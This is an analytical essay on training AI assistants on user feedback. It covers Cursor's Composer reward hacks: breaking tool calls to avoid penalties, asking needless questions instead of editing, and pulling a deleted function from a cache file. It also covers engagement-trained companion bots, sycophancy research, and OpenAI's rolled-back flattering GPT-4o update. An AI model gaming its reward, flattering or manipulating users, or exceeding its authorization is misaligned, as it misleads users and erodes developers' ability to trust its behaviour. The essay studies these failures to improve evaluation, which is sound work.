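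*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains on such behaviour. Cursor gives users a version of its Composer model, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version through coding tests and releases it if the results haven't dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours. Because the data comes from the current version or one very close to it, Cursor largely avoids the problem with old logs described earlier.

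In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. If these are relative changes, the gains are small. For example, if 70% of edits had stayed before, about 71.6% would stay afterwards. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates or margins of error.

Composer also became 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. Chai Research, which makes companion chatbots, found that conversations became 3% shorter when it added one second of delay to its replies. Cursor could have tested whether the code had improved by slowing the new version to the old one's speed for some users and comparing the edits they kept with those kept by users of the old version.

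Frequent updates also make it hard to trace problems that are slow to surface. At full pace, a fault that users take a week to notice will have appeared more than 30 versions earlier. A team that trains this quickly needs to record which version wrote each edit, and should keep a small group of users on an older version for comparison.

### Two ways Composer avoided a penalty

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in a set format, called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

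Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so trying is worse than having the example discarded, which earns 0. Discarded examples didn't directly teach Composer to break its calls, but training made failed attempts less likely, which presumably made other outputs more likely, including broken calls. Showing nothing in Cursor Tab also earns 0, but the designers intended that option, whereas they created Composer's by accident.

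Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than any attempt with some chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem. A team could look for it by tracking what share of examples it discards and whether hard tasks are overrepresented among them.

The second hack was less obvious because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a reply without an edit couldn't earn a penalty for bad code. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request could mean several things, such as "a better login page", but they waste the user's time when the request is clear and merely difficult.

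Nothing in the reward discouraged excessive questions, so without intervention the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change. One solution would be to judge the whole exchange, including the edit that follows the user's answer, so that a question is rewarded only if it leads to better code. Penalising every question would discourage the useful ones too.

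### Chai's longer conversations

Companion apps don't produce code for users to keep or delete. The best-documented attempt to train one on user behaviour, at Chai Research, used conversation length and return visits. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They considered engagement and entertainment the critical properties of a social chatbot, and assumed that people who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and come back.

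The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the researchers had trained further on novels. It generated four replies to each message, and a small reward model selected which one to show. This method, best-of-n sampling with n = 4, left the chatbot itself unchanged. To train the reward model, the researchers used 50 million partial conversations and tried three labels. The first marked a reply as good if the user kept talking, the second if the user did not press the button for a different reply, and the third only if both were true.

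They then compared the three versions with the unassisted chatbot for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so +30.3% would mean a rise from, say, 10% of users to 13%. The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two versions is probably real, but the gap between the second and third could be due to chance. Conversation length and retention are evidently different kinds of engagement, and a team that uses length as a stand-in for retention could pick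 the wrong version.

The "keeps talking" label is also biased against replies that end a conversation. It marks the last reply as bad even if the user enjoyed the chat and left to go to bed. Hearts on Meta AI had the opposite bias, which taught a model to say "bye" too often. Chai's reward model would tend to score a graceful farewell low and prefer a reply that kept the user talking. Irvine and colleagues report no analysis of whether this happened.

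Their measurements are even less informative about the heaviest users. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Such extreme values make an average unstable, so the researchers calculated conversation length only from conversations of up to 100 messages. This is a reasonable statistical choice, but it leaves out the people most likely to have a problem with overuse. The researchers also did not measure whether users were better off.

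Chai's experiment is old, and later evidence about companion training is indirect. Meta's team for AI characters gave only a minor role to predictions of whether a user would continue. The audit of farewells found emotional manipulation in some of Chai's replies, but it doesn't show how Chai trains its models today.

### When real users are hard to fool

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get things done are "less forgiving". They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and that every attempted hack shows developers a flaw to fix.

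In both of Composer's hacks, the reward did not capture what users wanted. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call probably saw that something had gone wrong, but Cursor had discarded that example. A user who got a needless question may have found it reasonable, since only Cursor could see from its totals that Composer was asking everyone more questions than before.

Engineers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and Cursor's monitoring tools detected it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a model that left long chains of reasoning in code comments during simulated training, and the team added rewards to correct such habits. Live users supply realistic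 tasks and reactions, but someone has to examine the model's behavior in either setting.

The argument works best when a failure is quick and obvious. If a program crashes again after Composer reports a fix, the developer pastes in the new error instead of keeping the edit or moving on, and Cursor usually has her reaction within an hour of the edit. A confident explanation won't make the program run, so behaviour is much better evidence than an early thumbs-up for this kind of task.

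Even in programming, many faults take longer to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and the researchers' models suggest they slowed later work.

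The projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. They adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, when models were much less capable than they are now. But the result shows how kept code can be a misleading measure. Complicated code that works today stays in the project and counts as a success, and the people who struggle with it months later may not be the ones who accepted it. A team could check for this by scanning a sample of kept edits for faults and measuring how long later changes to the same files take.

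Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help when the result is easy to test. But a developer who returns after three hours to find changes in 40 files may check only that the program runs and miss a mistake she would have caught in a single edit.

When users ask for advice, their behaviour afterwards can be as misleading as a thumbs-up click. The woman who asked about her home office would probably have thanked the assistant and left without a follow-up question, which looks like success. The tax authority rejected her deduction nine months later. By then, a company that updated its model every five hours would have released about 1,300 versions, all building on data that counted her conversation as a success.

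Companionship is harder still, because users can see what is happening and still behave in the way the company rewards. In the farewell experiment, many people kept chatting only out of politeness. The chatbot hadn't fooled them, but a reward for longer conversations would have counted every reply in its favour.

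## Testing whether approved answers help the user

To find out whether people benefit from the answers they like, a team has to measure liking and benefit separately. The measure of benefit can be a test score, an expert's grade for the finished work or a loneliness questionnaire that never mentions AI, but it can't be another opinion of the assistant. The team then runs an A/B test and checks whether the version people like more also benefits them more.

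Correlating the two measures across users is easier, but it doesn't show whether the version with higher approval helps users more. Suppose a maths tutor comes in two versions, one that gives hints and one that gives full solutions, with 1,000 students on each. With hints, 60% of students approve of the tutor. On a later test without AI, those who approve average 75 points and the rest average 65. With solutions, 80% approve, and they average 68 points while the rest average 58. Students who approve score ten points higher within each version and about eight points higher overall, so approval seems to go with learning. But the average score is 71 with hints and 66 with solutions, so a team that chose the version with the higher approval rating would choose the worse tutor.

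### Half a million rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues compared approval with signs of harm among real users, though without random assignment. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs (for example, by agreeing that her colleagues were spying on her), her value judgements (by calling her partner toxic) or her actions (by writing a break-up message that she sent unchanged). Claude Opus 4.5 graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

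Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found a severe risk to the user's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, to their value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and to their actions in 1 in 6,000. Personal topics were riskier, with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carrying a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

To study approval, the researchers turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the positivity rate of risky conversations with the average for the whole set, and did the same for conversations with signs that the harm had happened:

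| What Claude might distort | Positivity rate with a moderate or severe risk | Positivity rate with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The table suggests that a company can rely on later thumbs-down clicks to correct the score only when users notice the harm. Some people who had sent a message written by Claude wrote that they regretted it instantly, and ratings of such conversations were low. People who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, sometimes after losing money or damaging a relationship, and their ratings stayed high. A company that trained on those ratings would reinforce the replies that had misled these users.

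However, this pattern comes partly from how the researchers identified actual harm. For actions, the signs often included regret, as Sharma and colleagues point out, and people who express regret tend to click thumbs-down. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that Claude wrote, 200 regret it and 40 of those say so in the same conversation. The low positivity rate describes only those 40. Another 160 regret the message without saying so, and the remaining 800 may be happy with it. For beliefs, the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a thumbs-up. The finding that misled users can remain satisfied still matters, but the table can't show how often they do.

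The study also can't show that the risky replies caused the high ratings. The researchers found the same pattern within every topic, so it isn't merely the result of people rating relationship advice more kindly than code. But the users who trust Claude most may be both the most willing to hand over a decision and the most likely to give a thumbs-up. To find out how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message, researchers would need to run an experiment that randomly assigns the style of reply.

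Sharma and colleagues ran one experiment, which tested a reward model instead of users. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. Training on a broader standard than thumbs-up clicks may therefore avoid making the problem worse, but it didn't remove the problem in this experiment.

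### A writing assistant that made people plan

An assistant can also help people in a way they dislike. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 US adults to write two workplace documents with GPT-5.3. One was a proposal on a four-day week for city employees, the other a plan for hybrid working. Before the assistant drafted the first document, a randomly chosen half of the writers had to fill in planning panels about who the reader was, what the text should achieve and how to divide up the task. The other half had an ordinary chat window, and nobody had the panels for the second document.

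GPT-5.4 graded all 594 documents after the researchers removed the formatting. Human raters graded 117 of them with the formatting left in. The researchers used ten of those to calibrate the AI judge and the other 107 to compare its grades with the human ones. Three days later, they asked the writers what their documents had been about.

| Panels group compared with chat group | First document | Second document, without panels |
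|---|---|---|
| Quality, AI judge (scale of 1–4) | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Quality, human raters (same criteria) | +0.44 | +0.43 |
| Minutes spent | 27.8 against 16.4 | 10.8 against 10.6 |
| Workload (scale of 1–10) | 4.7 against 4.0 | 4.1 against 3.9 |
| Remembered the topic | 65% against 46% | 54% against 38% |
| Helpfulness of the AI (scale of 1–5) | −0.34 | Not asked |

The panels group wrote better documents but found the assistant less helpful and felt less in control. A team that relied on helpfulness ratings would have removed the panels. Kewenig and colleagues compare this to research on teaching, in which students learned more from classes that made them work but rated those classes lower.

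The users' low ratings weren't necessarily a mistake, though. The first document took 11 minutes longer and was only slightly better by the AI judge's marks, so a busy person could reasonably decide the improvement wasn't worth the extra time. The second document is better evidence for the panels, because the improvement carried over and took no extra time. But people rated the assistant's helpfulness before they wrote the second document, so their ratings couldn't reflect that benefit.

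The size of the benefit is also uncertain. On the 107 documents in that comparison, the human raters saw a difference about six times as large as the AI judge did. The documents written with panels had more headings, which may have impressed the human raters. The memory result comes from the 159 people who answered the later survey, and its margins of error are very wide. People also only had to name the topic, which is a weak test of memory, although fewer than half of the chat group could do so for the first document.

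### Likes and well-being

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes in users' well-being. They asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing about things they were grateful for, either in a letter to someone or in a private reflection. One version of the AI assistant suggested the next words, while the other asked questions, such as how a friendship had enriched the writer's hobby. People could give each question a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Everyone filled in the same well-being questionnaires before and after writing.

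Of the 199 people assigned the questioning assistant, 110 rated at least one question, and they liked almost 87% of the questions they rated. People who gave a larger share of likes also had a better opinion of the system afterwards (correlation 0.33). But the share of likes had no significant correlation with changes in life satisfaction, gratitude, mood or moral elevation, which is the feeling of being uplifted by other people's goodness (correlations from −0.09 to 0.15).

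Likes may still carry information about well-being. With 110 people, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.32. The high proportion of likes also left little variation that could correlate with anything else. But given this result, a team can't assume a link between likes and well-being without testing for one.

Users' ratings matched the benefit more closely when Bui and colleagues compared the two assistants. People rated the one that suggested words higher for usability and overall experience, and their mood improved slightly more. Their balance of good and bad feelings rose by between 0.8 and 1.6 points on a scale from −24 to 24, while people with the questioning assistant showed no gain. Life satisfaction and gratitude rose about equally in both groups.

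Even so, the comparison doesn't settle which design is better. Some people disliked the questioning assistant because it didn't work, and 16% reported errors or said it never appeared, compared with 11% for the other assistant. People who got questions felt more strongly that the text was their own, which may matter more in a letter to one's mother than a brief lift in mood. Because everyone had an AI assistant, the study can't show whether either was better than writing alone.

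### Advice that takes the user's side

When people ask for advice about a quarrel, they may approve most of the answer that makes the quarrel harder to end. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a version that took their side, and the other half got one that told them they had acted badly. They then answered questions on seven-point scales:

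| Question | Effect of the version that took the user's side |
|---|---|
| How good were the answers? | +0.46 |
| Would you use this model again for similar questions? | +0.61 |
| Were you in the right? | +1.04 |
| Would you apologise or try to repair things? | −0.49 |

An A/B test that counted only ratings and intended return visits would have favoured the flattering version. The same pattern appeared in the two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. When people wrote to the other party in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the AI, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

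The Reddit disputes come with an outside verdict, even if it reflects the tastes of one forum. In the live conversations, nobody knew who was to blame. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them being less willing to apologise may be no loss. The experiments also had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as agreement, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. They measured people's intentions after one conversation, not whether anyone reconciled.

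People can rate a reply low and still be influenced by its flattery, so a low rating is weak evidence of healthy scepticism. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but flattery influenced them just as much.

The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested often flattered users in this way, endorsing what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In the Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the GPT-4o and Llama 3 models included in the test, so current rates may differ.

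### Heavy use and loneliness

Single conversations can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot every day. In a study published in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. People who spent more time on it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. A company that measured satisfaction by engagement would count them among its most satisfied users.

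The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of topic, but people chose how long to talk, so this finding doesn't come from the randomised part of the study. People who were already lonely may have talked more as a result. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it can't account for someone whose relationship ends in the second week and who then feels lonelier and talks to the chatbot more.

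The averages show no dramatic effect either. Loneliness in the whole group fell slightly over the month, to about the norm for the general population. Emotional dependence was 1.45 out of 5 after the first week and 1.42 after the fourth. People socialised a little less. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no group to show how the month would have gone without one.

Loneliness can lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier, according to a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026).

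A better test randomly assigns the use itself. Researchers can't force people to confide in a chatbot, but they can ask a randomly chosen half to do so. Suppose 50% of the people who were asked have a personal conversation every day, compared with 10% of those who weren't, and the asked group's average loneliness is 0.04 points higher. If the request affects loneliness only through those conversations, they raised loneliness by an average of 0.04/0.40, or 0.1 points, among the people the request persuaded.

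Fréget, Reshef and Senik used this design with French adults in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked the treatment group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the treatment group, and life satisfaction fell. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that the treatment group found their conversations more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. The treatment group also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

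This is stronger evidence of cause than the OpenAI and MIT study provides, and it shows that pleasant conversations occurred alongside worse outcomes. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have affected their answers. The effect may also differ between people who chat because a researcher asked them to and people who seek out a chatbot themselves, since the second group may have less company to lose.

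Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots with different personalities. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one 15-minute conversation with a warm, empathetic bot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A helpful bot without empathy had a small effect and a useless one had none. Talking to the warm bot daily for a week also reduced loneliness.

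The comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment with 296 new university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The length of the study matters too. Chatting with an AI can make someone feel better for an evening but lonelier after a month if it replaces too much time with friends, so asking users how they feel at the end of a conversation measures only the short-term relief.

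### Whose judgement of benefit counts

In all these comparisons, researchers decided what would count as a benefit, and users may have good reasons to disagree. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings in their data could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which they don't regard as harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and people who rely on GPS have lost little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Anthropic notes that users in the risky conversations it studied were rarely passive, and asked for what they got with requests such as "write this for me". Someone who freezes when she has to write to her landlord may know that the assistant's words aren't hers and still want them. Warmth can also be worth having even when it doesn't solve the user's problem.

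The researchers' measures of benefit can also be gamed. Sharma and colleagues found that their AI grader sometimes graded identical advice differently depending on whether the reply included a phrase such as "but you know best". If a company trained an assistant to score well with this grader, the assistant could learn to add that phrase while still making every decision for the user.

People can't knowingly prefer flattery they haven't noticed. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", although it had merely agreed with them. Unlike someone who chose to be comforted, a user who wanted an impartial opinion and got flattery has been misled. False beliefs are the clearest case, because the user approves of the answer only as long as she thinks it's true.

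A team can test whether users want the reply they prefer or haven't noticed what it leaves out by telling them how the options differ. Suppose 70% of users prefer the reply that takes their side in a quarrel. The team shows the same two replies to another random group, with a note that the first supports the user and leaves out the other person's view, while the second includes that view. If 65% still choose the first reply, most of them probably want support. If the share drops to 30%, much of the original preference came from not noticing what was missing. The note has to be accurate and neutral, since a label like "biased" would produce the drop by itself.

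Another test is to ask users, before a month of daily conversations, to predict how lonely they will be at the end. If they expect to feel lonelier and still want the conversations, they may value the company enough to accept the loneliness. If they expect to feel less lonely but end up lonelier, their approval was based on a wrong prediction. People could also try both versions of a product before choosing. In the writing experiment, researchers could wait until participants had written the second document and seen the grades for both, then ask whether they want the planning panels back.

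Even an informed preference doesn't always settle what the assistant should do. Its advice can affect other people, such as the sister on the other side of a quarrel, who never agreed to advice that makes an apology less likely. One person can also have conflicting preferences at different times. In the earlier experiments, each simulated gambler had a single wish. At midnight, a real gambler who is trying to stop may want encouragement to bet and sincerely give it a thumbs-up, then be angry at breakfast that she got it. A company that wants to respect her judgement could ask her in the morning how the assistant should respond next time, and then follow her instructions at midnight.

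## Deciding whether to launch: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had a new version of ChatGPT that users preferred in an A/B test but some of its own testers distrusted. OpenAI released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

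OpenAI explained the decision in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in the longer May 2 account mentioned at the start. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check their accounts.

### From many candidates to one release

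GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI updated it in April 2025. OpenAI says its engineers usually test many small changes to training separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate the result. The changes in this update were meant to improve the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of its data, among other things. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

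Engineers built many candidates and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that employees called HH won. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and thought it felt off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

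OpenAI and the employees broadly agree on these events, but they differ in some details:

| | OpenAI's posts | Employees, as the Times reports |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | Model Behavior found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and set up a Slack channel about sycophancy |
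| Reason for launching | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics counted for more than the testers' impressions |
| Cause of the flattery | Several changes combined, with thumbs data a likely contributor | Too much weight on conversations that users had liked |

The accounts of expert testing are hard to reconcile. OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Perhaps employees discussed it on Slack but nobody recorded it as a test result. If so, the people deciding on the launch may have heard only that the tone was odd, even though colleagues had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

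### How much the thumbs reward explains

OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that ChatGPT's memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post gives results for a version without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious way to measure that reward's contribution.

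Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.20 below a candid one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering reply's score. The candid reply still leads by 0.12 with one change and by 0.04 with two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and training starts to favour flattery. To find out which change matters most, a team can compare the full combination with three versions that each leave one change out.

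Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o long before the thumbs reward. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained on the answers. People who worked on the model told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on science or reasoning tests but did far better than expected on LMArena. Engineers kept relying on such data for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

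Sycophancy also comes from sources other than user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it in several families of models at successive stages of training. Some kinds of sycophancy were already present in the base models, and others increased sharply during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies. Removing the thumbs reward might therefore have made HH less flattering but still not candid.

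The version that replaced HH was also flattering. Employees called it GG, and OpenAI had released it in late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in a period when it often agreed with whatever users told it. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for all the harm that people attribute to GPT-4o's flattery that year.

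### Why each check missed the problem

OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but it used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

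OpenAI employees were already working on sycophancy tests, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Such a test might well have caught HH, whose flattery was easy to see, but a model with subtler flattery could have passed. Williams and colleagues found that a model's scores on standard sycophancy tests often barely changed after training taught it to encourage gamblers.

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win clicks with flattery would also do well in the test. People may also come back to an assistant because it praises them, so return visits may not be an independent check. OpenAI could not tell from these measures whether users liked HH for its help or its praise.

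The A/B test may have been right that most users liked HH, even though thousands of people posted examples of its flattery. If one user in a thousand dislikes a version enough to complain publicly, a test with 20,000 people would produce about 20 complaints, which are easy to overlook. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would produce 500,000 complaints after launch.

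Averages can also hide serious problems in a small group. After a later model launched, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include only about 70 of them. If a new version made their conversations worse, the average over all users would barely change, so a team has to look for the effect separately.

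Expert testers were better placed than users to notice flattery. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may believe it, but a tester who tries 50 plans and gets the same answer for all of them knows that the praise means nothing. However, OpenAI's testers had no agreed way to turn that impression into a reason to stop the launch. Some were also more concerned about changes in tone and style, which can sound like a matter of taste.

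### What the testers' doubts were worth

OpenAI saw the decision as a choice between good test results and the "subjective flags" of a few experts. But the A/B results weren't evidence against the experts' concern, so they shouldn't have made the choice difficult.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers raise concerns about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would raise concerns about 8 of the 10 bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. So only 8 of the 26 updates they raised concerns about, or 31%, would have a serious problem.

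Now suppose the update also wins its A/B test. If flattering versions win as often as good ones, the chance of a problem is still 31%. If they win more often, because people like flattery, the win raises that chance. A high thumbs-up score can be evidence that users won't find a reply unhelpful or rude, but not that they will like it for the right reason.

With these numbers, the testers would still be wrong more than two thirds of the time, so giving them a permanent veto would block many good updates. But OpenAI could have postponed the launch for a week, collected the replies that bothered the testers and compared HH with older versions on a few hundred similar prompts. Users would have lost little by waiting a week for a better personality. Because the launch was rushed, OpenAI had to roll the update back publicly, and ChatGPT encouraged some users to make dangerous decisions. According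 to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), it endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give expert testing more weight, describe known limitations in release notes and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

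In its shorter post, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This would help with replies that please people at first but annoy them by the next day. It wouldn't necessarily help with replies that leave people with false beliefs, since Anthropic's data suggest that people can stay satisfied after an assistant misleads them.

According to a Georgetown Law brief, by the end of July OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update and what results a model needed for release.

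More evidence came in August with GPT-5, the next default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that its faster version did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o on an offline sycophancy test. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they compare GPT-5 with a model known for flattery. But the A/B tests now measured sycophancy, which they had missed in April.

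Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. One wrote in a popular Reddit post that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. These complaints, like those about flattery in April, came from vocal users, so neither set shows what most people wanted. But the GPT-5 complaints do show that a less flattering model can take away something people valued, and a launch review should count that as a drawback.

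OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question". According to its announcement, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, sycophancy did not rise in internal tests. The developer was annoyed to see "Great question!" appearing in replies. Still, testing warmth and sycophancy separately is an improvement on the April update, because a team can then try to keep the warmth without the bad advice.

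OpenAI's launch rules have since become stricter for other kinds of behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. In September 2026, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model showed more deception than the previous one.

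The cancellation fits the 2025 promise to block launches over deception and unreliability. It is weaker evidence about flattery, which wasn't among the reported reasons. A model that exceeds its instructions may cause trouble for its users, whereas HH pleased them. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model failed a sycophancy test but attracted more daily users.

### The case for counting return visits

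OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial because researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do, and that less time in the product often means it worked. But OpenAI also tracks how many people come back each day, week or month, and treats this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

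This argument is reasonable for many tasks, because people eventually abandon a bad spreadsheet assistant, however charming it is, and returning takes more effort than clicking a thumb. But according to the employees, HH also raised daily returns, so an increase can come from flattery as well as usefulness. A team can learn more by checking who returns and why. A new version is probably more useful if it brings back people who need help with spreadsheets, but if most of the increase comes from people who already spend hours a day seeking reassurance, the team should look at their conversations before treating the increase as an improvement.

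OpenAI's growth goals make such an increase harder to question. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year, which means at least 10 million more users for a product already used by hundreds of millions of people a day.

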